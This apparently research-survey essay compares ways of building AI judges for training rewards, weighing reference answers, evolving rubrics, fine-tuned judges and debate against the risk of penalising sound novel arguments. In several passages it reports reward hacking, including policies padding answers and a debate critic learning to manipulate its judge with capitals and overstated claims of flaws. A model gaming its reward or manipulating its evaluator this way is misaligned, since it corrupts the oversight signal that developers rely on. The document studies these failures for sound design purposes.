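N is the share of answers that are sound and novel, and FNₙ is the rate at which the judge rejects them. U is the share that are unsound, and FP is the rate at which the judge accepts them. R is the loss from rejecting a sound novel answer, and A is the loss from accepting an unsound one. Answers that are sound but familiar don't affect the comparison if both designs treat them alike.

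A judge can wrongly reject answers much more often than it wrongly accepts them. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that have official answers. Measured against human ratings, it wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Each wrong acceptance would have to do 12 times as much harm as a wrong rejection for the two errors to do equal harm overall. Some of the rejected answers were merely underspecified, so these figures do not measure a novelty penalty.

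In an invented example, a judge with a reference rejects 60% of sound novel essays and accepts 10% of unsound ones. Without the reference, it rejects 20% of the sound essays and accepts 40% of the unsound ones. Each error has a weight of 1, and the judge grades 1,000 essays.

| Essays | Judge | Sound novel essays rejected | Unsound essays accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sound novel, 400 unsound | With reference | 12 | 40 | 52 |
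| 20 sound novel, 400 unsound | Without reference | 4 | 160 | 164 |
| 300 sound novel, 200 unsound | With reference | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| 300 sound novel, 200 unsound | Without reference | 60 | 80 | 140 |

When sound novel essays are rare, removing the reference saves 8 of them but lets in 120 more unsound essays. That is worthwhile only if losing a sound novel essay is more than 15 times as bad as accepting an unsound one. A developer who wants a model to find new arguments might accept that ratio, but one who wants reliable explanations of known positions would not. When sound novel essays are common, removing the reference is better if losing one is at least half as bad as accepting an unsound essay.

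These totals hold only if the essays and the error rates stay the same, but training changes both. A policy trained with the reference would learn to write fewer novel essays, while one trained without it would learn which unsound essays the judge accepts. In the example with many novel essays, removing the reference gives a lower total only while the judge accepts fewer than 70% of the unsound ones. Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before self-play and 91% afterwards.

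## Designs that keep a reference but admit other answers

A reference answer helps a judge catch unsound answers, so several designs keep it but try to accept other good answers too. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from olympiad proofs, chatbot answers and research reports.

### Instructions that treat the reference as one good answer

The easiest change is to present the reference in the judge's prompt as one answer that would be good enough. One grader prompt in *QED-Nano* describes the reference solution as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity". If a proof uses another valid method, the judge matches its steps to equivalent checkpoints in the marking scheme and awards those points.

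*QED-Nano* compared five grader prompts on 438 human-graded proofs of 22 problems, using the small model GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. For both the judge and the human graders, it measured how far each proof's score was above or below the average for that problem. The error is the average gap between the judge's deviation and the human graders' deviation. Like GRPO, this measure is unaffected by uniform harshness.

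| Prompt | Main instruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ProofBench, strict | Follow the scheme and penalise omitted steps | 1.21 |
| GIMO | Check every step and classify each error | 1.36 |
| ProofBench, flexible | Treat the scheme as advice | 1.43 |
| Simple | Compare the proof with the checkpoints | 1.56 |
| OPC | Follow the scheme exactly | 1.57 |

Strictness alone doesn't explain the ranking, because the strict ProofBench prompt did best and the OPC prompt, which is at least as rigid, did worst.

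The comparison also doesn't test the sentence about sufficiency. The strict prompt that contains it also has the judge deduct points for omitted steps, and a proof by another method will usually omit some. The best-performing version gave the judge no reference solution, so the sentence had nothing to apply to. On a second set of proofs, with Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the standard, adding a reference slightly increased the error in all three judge settings, for example from 1.19 to 1.26.

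Ma and colleagues had found the opposite with three other judges, which ranked proofs less accurately under the strict instruction. GPT-OSS-20B may need firmer guidance. The proofs it graded may also matter, because they came from MathArena, where many model-written proofs score zero, so a judge given a harsh prompt had fewer valid proofs to misjudge.

A marking scheme can also list several routes. One geometry scheme in *QED-Nano* offers seven points for either a proof based on a theorem about paired points or a direct calculation of angles. But a scheme for a counting problem gives no credit for unfinished attempts at one approach, which it describes as "generally intractable". The scheme, which is written by a model, therefore fixes in advance which routes can earn partial credit.

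An instruction about sufficiency would do little to help an argument like Gettier's, because it relies on the reference being right. It lets the judge accept other routes to the reference's conclusion, but if the reference is "Knowledge is justified true belief" and deserves full marks, an answer that refutes it must be wrong. A prompt for philosophy would also have to say that the reference may be mistaken and that the judge should assess how well each answer supports its own conclusion.

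### Several references instead of one

*RefGrader* uses many known solutions to each problem, collected from an online forum. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades a proof in five steps:

1. It groups the known solutions that have the same main ideas in the same order.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof.
3. It breaks that group's representative solution into main steps and smaller sub-steps.
4. It divides seven points among the main steps.
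5. It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference, and applies the rubric.

Developers can run the first, third and fourth steps once per problem and store the results, so each new proof needs only two model calls. The table gives the average absolute error on two sets of proofs, on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Method | MathArena | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
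| Closest reference, no rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| All five steps | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| All five steps, with points for milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

The single call performed poorly. Giving every proof the average score would have produced errors of about 1.87 and 1.68. The rubric produced most of the improvement, while a well-matched reference alone helped much less. In the last version, the rubric awards points for proving an intermediate result or an equivalent one, which suits unusual methods better than a list of prescribed steps.

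On the Shortlist, all the grading methods gave fully correct proofs a 6 or 7. This suggests that the references did little to lower the scores of complete proofs, though *RefGrader* does not report how many of those proofs used unusual approaches.

The design has three weak points for unusual answers. First, the matching step must choose a group even when none fits. If the proof shares no main idea with any group, the tie-breaking rule selects the first group on the list, and the judge applies a rubric made for a different method.

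Second, the judge treats any contradiction with the reference as an error in the proof. That is reasonable if the reference is correct, because two correct proofs cannot contradict each other. *RefGrader* assumes that the forum solutions are correct, but its grouping prompt keeps attempts that are "potentially incorrect" and chooses each group's representative for brevity, originality and clean typesetting. A mistake in a forum post could therefore count against a correct proof.

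Third, an incomplete solution earns less if it takes an unexpected approach. A student who completes two of the three sub-steps in a three-point step might get two points. An incomplete alternative to that step gets none, "even if the core insight is correct". The less familiar approach can therefore score two points lower, out of seven, for equal progress.

The rule about contradictions is a bigger problem in philosophy, where a good set of references would include opposing views, so an essay that contradicts one may agree with another. A judge with references from 1962 would probably mark Gettier wrong at the step where he denies that Smith has knowledge, while a judge with present-day references could match his answer to similar ones and grade it fairly.

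More references help only if one of them contains the argument. If an argument appears in 1% of essays, the chance that a random set of 50 includes it is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

For an argument that nobody has written down before, the chance is zero.

### A reference made from the answer itself

In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the reference from the answer being graded. One model call revises the answer to improve it, or returns it unchanged if it is already good enough. A second call judges the original with the revision as the reference. When the judge compares two answers, the software picks one at random for revision and shows the reviser the other as a source of ideas.

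The table shows how well GPT-4's judgments matched human ones. The first three columns give the percentage of correct choices between two chatbot answers, and the last two give Kendall's tau for scores. The independent references were GPT-4's own answers in the first three columns and human texts in the last two.

| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar | Translation | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
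| None | 81.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Independent | 81.5 | 67.7 | 79.9 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Revised answer | 83.0 | 72.9 | 79.0 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The extra model call does not explain the gains over judging with no reference. When GPT-4 judged each chatbot pair three times without a reference and took a majority vote, it reached only 81.2%, 71.9% and 74.9%.

An independent reference helped the judge score translations, which tend to resemble one another, but made it worse at scoring story endings. On LLMBar, where the instructions usually allow only one good answer, an independent reference helped slightly more than a revision did. So a revision seems most useful where good answers vary widely.

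In one example from the paper, the story began with a two-year-old eating an apple. The human reference had the child choke, while the graded ending had him drop some apples. People gave this ending an average of 3.8 out of 5. GPT-4 gave it 1 with the human reference and 3 when the reference was a revised version of the graded ending. But GPT-4 also gave it 1 with no reference, so the human reference was not the only cause of the low score.

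This method could work well for Gettier. A good reviser would tidy his prose and keep his argument against the standard definition, so the judge would compare two versions of the same argument. But a reviser might "correct" his conclusion to match the standard definition, and the revision would then have the same effect as the original reference.

An unsound essay also gets a reference based on it, and the reviser may keep a persuasive mistake. The judge then sees that mistake in a text that the prompt calls "a reliable reference answer". Seeing the policy's answer misled Zhou's judge even when the judge solved each problem itself, and revision creates a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues did not use their method as a training reward, so they did not test whether a policy would learn to write mistakes that the reviser misses.

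In another of the paper's examples, the user asked which group the words "happy" and "joyful" belong to. One answer and the revision were both just "Emotions", and the judge chose that answer, as people had. But a bad answer will also match the reference perfectly if the reviser leaves it unchanged, which is a further weakness of comparisons between two answers.

### Criteria rewritten during training

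A rubric written before training can't anticipate every good argument the policy will produce. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, therefore trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write research reports while another model kept adding to the rubric. Before training, a model searched the web for each question and wrote initial criteria, which remained in use throughout. Each training step then worked as follows:

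1. The policy wrote several reports on the same question.
2. GPT-4.1 read them and added criteria for strengths and faults that the existing rubric missed.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scored every report on each criterion, and the scores updated the policy.
4. The software removed added criteria on which every report had scored the same. It kept a limited number of the rest, starting with those whose scores varied most.

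The average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower without the added criteria, and the gap widened as training continued. In a test on a single question, the policy started putting Python code into a survey article. GPT-4.1 added criteria against this, and the code became less common. The method also worked when Qwen3-8B, a small and much weaker model, replaced both GPT models. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

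For a novel argument, the appeal is that the rubric writer sees the argument before the judge scores it. Under the rubric invented earlier for the question about knowledge, Gettier got 4 points out of 12 and a standard essay could get all 12. Suppose the rubric writer adds a five-point criterion for describing a justified true belief that is not knowledge. The scores become:

Gettier: (4 + 5) ÷ (12 + 5) = 0.53

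standard essay: 12 ÷ 17 = 0.71

The gap shrinks from 0.67 to 0.18, but the standard essay still wins because the initial criterion that rewards its conclusion stays in place.

The rule for removing criteria also works against rare arguments. If a share p of the reports satisfies a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation of the scores on it is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.33 when one report in eight satisfies the criterion and 0.5 when half of them do, so a criterion for a rare strength is among the first removed when there are too many. If none of the policy's next answers to the question makes the argument that a criterion rewards, they all score zero on it and the software deletes the criterion. A criterion that rewarded Gettier's argument when it first appeared may therefore be gone by the next time the policy produces the argument.

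Initial criteria based on web searches may also favor the standard position more strongly. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of these criteria specified what an answer should claim or mention, compared with 22% of criteria written without a search. Specific criteria help a judge check facts in a research report. But in philosophy, a criterion like "states that knowledge requires justification, truth and belief" leaves less room for other answers than "discusses what knowledge requires".

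Later projects vary the method:

- *RARE* (2026) replaces "saturated" criteria, which no longer separate the policy's answers, and keeps the rest. A criterion that rewards the standard conclusion would become saturated only when every answer agreed with it, and by then the policy would have stopped writing dissenting answers.
- *EvoRubric* (2026) has the policy write new criteria itself and rewards it partly for agreement among its attempts, though the paper notes that consensus "does not establish correctness". A criterion that recognised a rare argument might win little agreement.
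- *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the policy, on the grounds that fixed rubrics cannot adapt as the policy's answers change.

Revising the criteria during training can take only modestly more judge calls. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a separate project from *EvoRubric*, counts 40 calls per update for an earlier method that does this and 32 for a fixed rubric written by experts.

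### Credit for points the scheme does not list

Marking schemes for essay examinations often list the points that examiners expect and then allow credit for any other valid point. A rubric for an AI judge could include the same clause. It would allow more than the instructions in *QED-Nano* and *RefGrader*, which credit an alternative step only if it serves the same purpose as a listed one. Under those instructions, Gettier's counterexample to the standard definition of knowledge would get no credit, because it doesn't serve the purpose of any step that a rubric for that definition would list.

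Suppose the invented 12-point rubric allows up to five points for unlisted arguments but caps the total at 12. With all five, Gettier's score rises from 0.33 to 0.75. A complete standard essay still scores higher, at 1, because the clause adds points for a new argument without removing those reserved for the expected conclusion. If the rubric makes that conclusion a condition for passing, the clause does not help Gettier.

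The judge also has to decide what counts as valid without help from the reference, so it is lenient on this part of the score, as reference-free judges are. A policy could exploit this leniency by padding essays with points that sound plausible. Capping the extra credit would reduce the damage. Designers could also require the judge to identify each new point and explain how it supports the essay's conclusion before giving credit for it.

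### Rewards for quality and difference

Developers can also reward answers that differ from the policy's other answers to the same question. The judge still scores quality, with or without a reference, and a second model or a formula measures difference. One simple measure is the share of the other answers that make a different main argument. The reward is then:

reward = quality × difference

In the earlier group of eight answers, the judge gives four sound standard answers 0.8 each, two sound novel answers 0.5 each and two unsound answers 0.3 each. If the standard answers all make the same argument and each of the others makes its own, the difference is 4/7 for each standard answer and 1 for each of the others. The table shows the resulting GRPO advantages.

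| Reward | Sound, standard | Sound, novel | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | +0.94 | −0.47 | −1.41 |
| Difference alone | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Quality × difference | +0.37 | +0.94 | −1.69 |

Rewarding difference alone favors unsound answers as much as novel ones, because there are many more ways to be wrong or incoherent than right. Asking a judge to assess originality may not solve this, since Nik Khah and Bahreini's trained judges could not reliably tell creative stories from scrambled words. Multiplying difference by quality works better in this example. Gettier's answer would gain from being rare even if the judge marked it down for contradicting the reference.

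Multiplication can still fail when the policy's answers are nearly all alike. If seven standard answers score 0.8 for quality and one unsound answer scores 0.3, each standard answer earns 0.8 × 1/7 = 0.11, while the unsound one earns 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Developers could prevent this by giving answers below a minimum quality no reward for being different, but a judge with a large novelty penalty might score Gettier's argument below the minimum too.

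If the measure of difference relies on wording, the policy can earn the reward by paraphrasing the standard argument. Even a good measure compares an answer only with the other answers in its group, so an old argument that the policy rarely uses would earn as much as a new one.

### Tests on unusual answers

None of the experiments on these designs separates unusual but sound answers from the rest. The *QED-Nano* and *RefGrader* results are averages over all the proofs, and those for *DR Tulu* are benchmark scores, so all could hide a penalty on unusual answers.

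The *RevisEval* experiments come closest. Zhang and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how similar the references were to the graded answers in six tasks. They also divided GPT-4's judging performance with each kind of reference by its performance without one, so a ratio below 1 means the reference made GPT-4 a worse judge.

| Task | Similarity to independent reference | Ratio, independent reference | Ratio, revised answer |
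|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Descriptions of data | 59 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| MT-Bench | 25 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Summaries | 24 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| AlpacaFarm | 13 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Story endings | 13 | 0.74 | 1.05 |

Independent references did the most harm in the two tasks where answers resembled the references least, and revision removed the harm in both. Reference anchoring would produce this pattern, but the comparison is between whole tasks, and story endings differ from translations in many other ways.

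The researchers also grouped MT-Bench answers by their similarity to the reference and found that reference-based evaluation was less accurate for dissimilar answers. However, the evaluation in that test just picked the answer with the higher BERTScore, so the result doesn't show how a judge would treat dissimilar answers.

Researchers could test this more directly with MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, which include human preferences, by selecting the pairs in which people preferred the answer less like the reference. If a judge often chose the answer more like the reference when given an independent reference, but not when given a revision or no reference, the independent reference would be the likely cause.

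## Designs that grade the argument without a reference answer

A judge without a reference answer needs another way to tell good arguments from bad, or it will accept too many bad ones. It can learn from arguments that experts have already rated, check whether claims are consistent, or test an argument against objections. These methods assess whether an argument works without comparing it to a reference answer, so they need not penalize Gettier's argument for contradicting the standard definition of knowledge.

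The evidence on rated arguments and consistency comes from philosophy and similar fields, while the evidence on debate comes mostly from mathematics, code and factual claims.

### Rating an argument in context

Cooper and colleagues argue that an argument is easier to rate when the rater can see what it responds to. In their example, Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that the theory handles infinite utilities poorly. His objection is solid, but nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases. A rater can see this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

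In their post on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, Cooper and colleagues apply this idea to new arguments. Suppose experts have rated three arguments against a position, and a model writes a fourth. The judge receives the position, the rubric and the three rated arguments, and rates the new one. They report that the judge's ratings are "fairly accurate" but give no figure.

In this design, the judge treats the reference answer as a position and rates how far an argument refutes it. If the position is "knowledge is justified true belief", Gettier's argument can't lose marks for contradicting it, because the task is to refute it. But the design only works for grading objections. To grade an essay that defends a new theory of knowledge, a developer would have to treat the essay as the position and have other models attack it, which amounts to a debate.

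The rated examples could themselves become anchors. Li and colleagues found that several judges moved their grades toward the score attached to a reference. The average overall rating in Cooper and colleagues' dataset was only a little above 0.3 in 2025, and many positions had only weak critiques. A judge might therefore see examples rated 0, 0.1 and 0.2 just before Gettier's argument. It could infer that the expert is strict, which is useful, or that arguments against this position are usually bad, which would hurt Gettier's grade. Researchers could test this by showing the judge the same new argument after weak examples and after strong ones, all correctly rated. Cooper and colleagues don't report such a test.

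Unlike a single reference, a set of examples can show that quite different arguments earn high marks. The main drawback is the expert time required. Rating a short argument takes about 5 to 15 minutes, so three examples for each of 1,000 questions would take 250 to 750 hours, though developers could reuse the examples for every answer to the same question.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

Fine-tuning lets a judge learn from expert ratings once and then grade arguments on new questions without rated examples. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a project from August 2026, fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. The judge reads a position and a critique and answers with a digit from 0 to 9. The software then calculates the rating by averaging the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

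This method needs no written reasoning and gives the same rating every time. Compared with reasoning first, it raised the untrained Qwen model's ranking error (the average loss on pairs of critiques) only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. Claude Opus 4.8's error rose more, from 0.050 to 0.065.

The training target for each critique is a bell curve centred on the expert's rating:

target(k) ∝ exp(−(k − m)² ÷ 2σ²)

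loss = −Σ target(k) × log p(k)

Here k is a digit from 0 to 9, m is the expert's rating on the same scale, σ is the width of the curve and p(k) is the probability that the judge gives to the digit. The targets add up to 1. A simpler loss that compared only the averages would let the judge match an expert rating of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The bell curve penalises that split heavily because most of its weight is on 4 and 5. It penalises near misses only lightly, which is appropriate because expert ratings are uncertain.

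The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways. Three passes through the training data reduced the ranking error in all five splits and closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8. The table shows the effect on the weak critiques in one test set, those the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the weak critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
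|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Fluent writing may have impressed the untrained judge. But the dataset also includes some model-written critiques chosen because other judges had overrated them, which could explain part of the difference between the two rows.

To find out whether the judge had merely learned to distrust a certain style, the researchers tested it on reworded critiques and on Mandarin translations. It kept its advantage over the untrained model on the reworded critiques, and its ratings stayed very close to those of the originals. On the translations, it did worse than the untrained model in two of the five splits. Longer training may solve this problem, judging by a follow-up on one split:

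| Training | Ranking error, English | Ranking error, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longer run did better even though it trained on 262 critiques instead of 343, so memorised wording can't explain the improvement. But a judge that favours familiar arguments could still pass this test, as it could any paraphrase test.

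The project also doesn't report how many strong critiques the trained judge rated too low. A judge that simply became harsher would stop giving weak critiques scores of 0.9 too. The lower ranking error shows that this judge didn't only become harsher, but it could still underrate a few unusual arguments.

Another limitation is that one person, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the current dataset. In the dispute over whether poverty reduces freedom, hers was the one low rating among four, so a judge trained on her ratings would learn the minority verdict. Having her check her own work helps. In a test on 52 critiques, her first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123 on a combined measure, and her rechecked ratings by 0.077. Rechecking is cheaper than hiring more experts, but it can't remove a bias she would still hold after reflection.

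Nobody appears to have trained a policy on this judge yet. The project team calls that a natural next step and expects reward hacking to be a major challenge. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), published a month later, used the dataset only to test how well its trained models rate critiques. Its tests do show how many fewer tokens a judge could use by outputting only one digit. When Qwen3.8-27B reasoned before rating, most of its responses hit the 1,024-token limit, and the researchers had to raise it to 4,096.

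### Tests of logical consistency

Some errors can be detected without expert ratings. ACCoRD, one of the two smaller tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, asks a model how probable a claim A is, and asks a separate copy how probable it is that A and B are both true. The second probability can't be higher than the first, whatever A and B are. Other items ask for preferences instead of probabilities. Cooper and colleagues had models generate nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types. Software checked them, and the team approved 567 by hand for use in the index.

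Gettier's argument fits this kind of test well. Let A be the claim that every justified true belief is knowledge, and let B be the claim that Smith has a justified true belief that is not knowledge. They can't both be true, so:

P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1

A model that gives the definition a probability of 0.9 and Gettier's verdict 0.8 fails the test, because the two are incompatible and their probabilities add up to more than 1. A model that agrees with Gettier (0.05 and 0.95) passes, and so does one that holds that Smith does know (0.95 and 0.05). The test doesn't penalize novelty because it doesn't grade which position is right. For the same reason, answers that are consistent but false also pass. A model that answers 0.5 to both questions passes too, so a policy trained on this test alone might learn to be vague.

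A judge could still filter essays for consistency by listing each essay's claims and looking for contradictions among them. This would catch some unsound essays at little risk to novel ones, provided the judge compared the claims only with one another. If it added "knowledge is justified true belief" from its own memory, Gettier's paper would fail again. ACCoRD tests the beliefs a model reports, not essays, so this use remains untested.

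### Judging by objections and replies

In a debate, one model attacks an answer and the judge decides whether the attack succeeds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models. Debate suits novel arguments because an answer has to withstand objections rather than resemble a reference answer.

*Beyond Natural Language* describes an exact rule for deciding which arguments survive, based on work by Dung from 1995. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) proposes a formal language for scientific claims. Its software first accepts every argument that nobody attacks. It then marks the arguments that these attack as defeated, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been defeated, and repeats. Gettier's case might look like this:

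1. Knowledge is justified true belief.
2. Smith has a justified true belief about the coins but no knowledge. (Attacks 1.)
3. Smith was not justified, because he reasoned from a falsehood. (Attacks 2.)
4. A person can be justified in believing something false. (Attacks 3.)

Nobody attacks argument 4, so the software accepts it. Argument 4 defeats argument 3, so Gettier's argument stands and defeats the definition. If a critic then adds an objection to argument 4 and nobody answers it, every verdict in the list reverses, even if the objection is terrible. The rule is based only on whether an objection stands unanswered, so someone still has to decide which objections are any good.

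The prompt in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), which concerns scientific hypotheses, has the judge decide only whether a reply answers, concedes, partly addresses or ignores each demand in a critique. The judge must not consider which side is right. This keeps the judge's own beliefs out of the verdict, but a reply that gives a bad reason still counts as an answer.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) deals with fields where new arguments can overturn a conclusion. The judge scores each objection and reply for logic and ethics, and one side wins only if its score is ahead by a set margin. Otherwise the dispute stays unresolved. That third verdict would suit philosophy, where a novel argument often ends in a standoff that should not count as a defeat. But the judge takes its standards from a written system of logic and one of ethics, so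 an essay that challenged the chosen ethics would still be judged against a canonical source.

### Answers that stand until someone finds an error

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) count an answer as correct unless a critic identifies a specific error that a judge can check, such as a counterexample or an invalid step, or shows that the answer omits something essential for checking it. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions and attempted one another's, which produced 2,464 answers. Other models judged the critiques, and people with advanced degrees decided the cases where the judging models disagreed.

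Checking a specific complaint was much easier than answering the questions. When a single model, even GPT-3.5, settled the disputes, the rankings of the eight models correlated at 0.98 or more with those based on human decisions. The human work took about 90 hours, and the models cost about $3,300, including preliminary experiments.

In 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) of surviving answers to the same question, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one had to be wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. Two wrong answers can also agree, so these figures don't give the full rate of false positives. In philosophy, contradictions between surviving answers would be less of a problem, because a good judge might well let both Gettier's argument and McGinn's defence of the old definition stand.

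Marro and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics and leave open whether it works for contested subjects such as ethics. The method depends on errors having short proofs that a judge can check. Philosophy has some of these. A famous one is Gettier's counterexample to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which a reader can grasp in a minute. Smith has good evidence that the man who will get a job has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true only by luck, because he will get the job himself and happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, though he knows neither fact. Accepting the counterexample requires judging that Smith lacks knowledge, which rests on intuition rather than calculation, so a judge committed to the definition could reject it.

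### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how much a critic helps on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows the gain in macro-F1 points over a version without the critic. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

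| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings with large gains, the critic reduced the false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left the false-negative rate about the same. The critics in these pairings were better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, and the judges checked what the critics claimed. In the other two pairings, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. These differences may explain why the gains varied, but five pairings are too few to be sure. Removing the later rounds of rebuttals made no measurable difference,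 so a single critique gives most of the benefit with less computation.

Elasky and colleagues consider false positives worse for training than false negatives, which only withhold reward from good answers. But false negatives are a bigger concern if they fall mainly on novel answers, and the study's average rate would not show whether they do.

### Training against a critic

An earlier experiment suggested that training models to debate could help judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had models argue about short stories that the judge could see only in quotations. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when the debaters were trained to win, but there was no such gain when a model was trained to persuade the judge without an opponent.

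Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used verdicts from debates to train a model stronger than the judge. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward r was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

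When Alice trained without Bob, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, the judge stayed about as reliable as at the start for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed this share of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

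For philosophy, the stability matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Bob also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem. The successful runs limited critiques to 150 words. Even then, Bob wrote in bold and capitals and told the judge that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe in a blog post with the same title as the paper. They accept that Bob may argue against correct solutions, because developers keep only Alice's first answer and want it to withstand the strongest critique.

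This arrangement could penalize a novel argument. Bob wins by persuading the judge, and the easiest way to attack Gettier in 150 words may be to point out that he contradicts the accepted definition. One possible remedy is to give Bob no credit for appeals to authority, a rule already in the rubric of Cooper and colleagues' dataset. Letting Alice reply might also help her against misleading objections. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round compensated for a weaker judge in training, although rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

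### Judges who already have an opinion

Debate can reduce the novelty penalty only if a good argument can change the judge's mind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on disputed claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, even when they held strong prior beliefs. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better.

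AI judges may be more stubborn than human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the prompt gave AI judges a prior belief and allowed them to revise it if the debate supplied strong enough reasons. The weaker models did not correct their judgments through debate, while humans did. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it also had the AI judges respond from the assigned perspective throughout. A judge in training would have its own beliefs, which could be easier or harder to change.

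Neither study covers philosophical essays, and no published experiment appears to have trained a policy through debate on philosophical questions. For tasks without clear answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate against a stronger model that is kept out of training. In philosophy, that model might share the judge's preference for standard positions, so expert ratings would be a safer check.

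### Separating new from wrong

An AI judge may mark an argument down for being unfamiliar. Designers can separate novelty from soundness by having one model search the literature for precedents and another assess soundness without seeing the search results. If the search found no precedents, the argument would be labeled accordingly, but its score wouldn't be lowered.

A search can answer only the first question. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports a blind test on 26 pairs of research ideas, each with one version that the researchers had carried out and one untested rewrite. A judge that saw only the text rated the rewrite higher in 10 pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better ideas, but a search of earlier papers can't show whether an untested idea works or whether an unpublished argument is sound.

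Searches also miss precedents that use unfamiliar terms. A search for "justified true belief" would probably miss Dharmottara's traveller and the mirage. Such misses do harm mainly because the novelty label affects the score.

The label could also help developers find false negatives. They could send an expert only the essays that the search labels new and the judge scores low. If 50 of 1,000 essays met both conditions, and each took as long to rate as a short critique, the expert would need about 4 to 12 hours.

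### Comparing errors and costs

No study has compared these designs on the same arguments, so the table's entries on novel arguments are inferences from how each design works. The other entries rest partly on the experiments.

| Design | Risk of rejecting sound novel arguments | Risk of accepting unsound arguments | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in context | Low to moderate; weak examples may pull the score down | Moderate; no published error rate | Expert ratings for every question |
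| Fine-tuned judge | Unknown; may copy one expert's bias | Much lower than before training, but untested against a policy | Several hundred expert ratings, then very cheap |
| Consistency test | Very low | High; consistent falsehoods pass | Several model calls per claim |
| One critique | Moderate; the judge may believe a bad objection | Lower if the critic is better than the judge | One extra answer from a strong model |
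| Literature search | Low if the result does not affect the score | High; it does not test soundness | A search for each argument |

Debate takes much more computation than the fine-tuned judge during training. With 512 answers per step, as in DeepSeek-R1, the fine-tuned judge would produce 512 one-digit ratings, while a debate with one critique and eight verdicts per answer would produce 512 critiques and 4,096 verdicts. Debate also slows training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, half of each batch went to improving the critic, and they had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.
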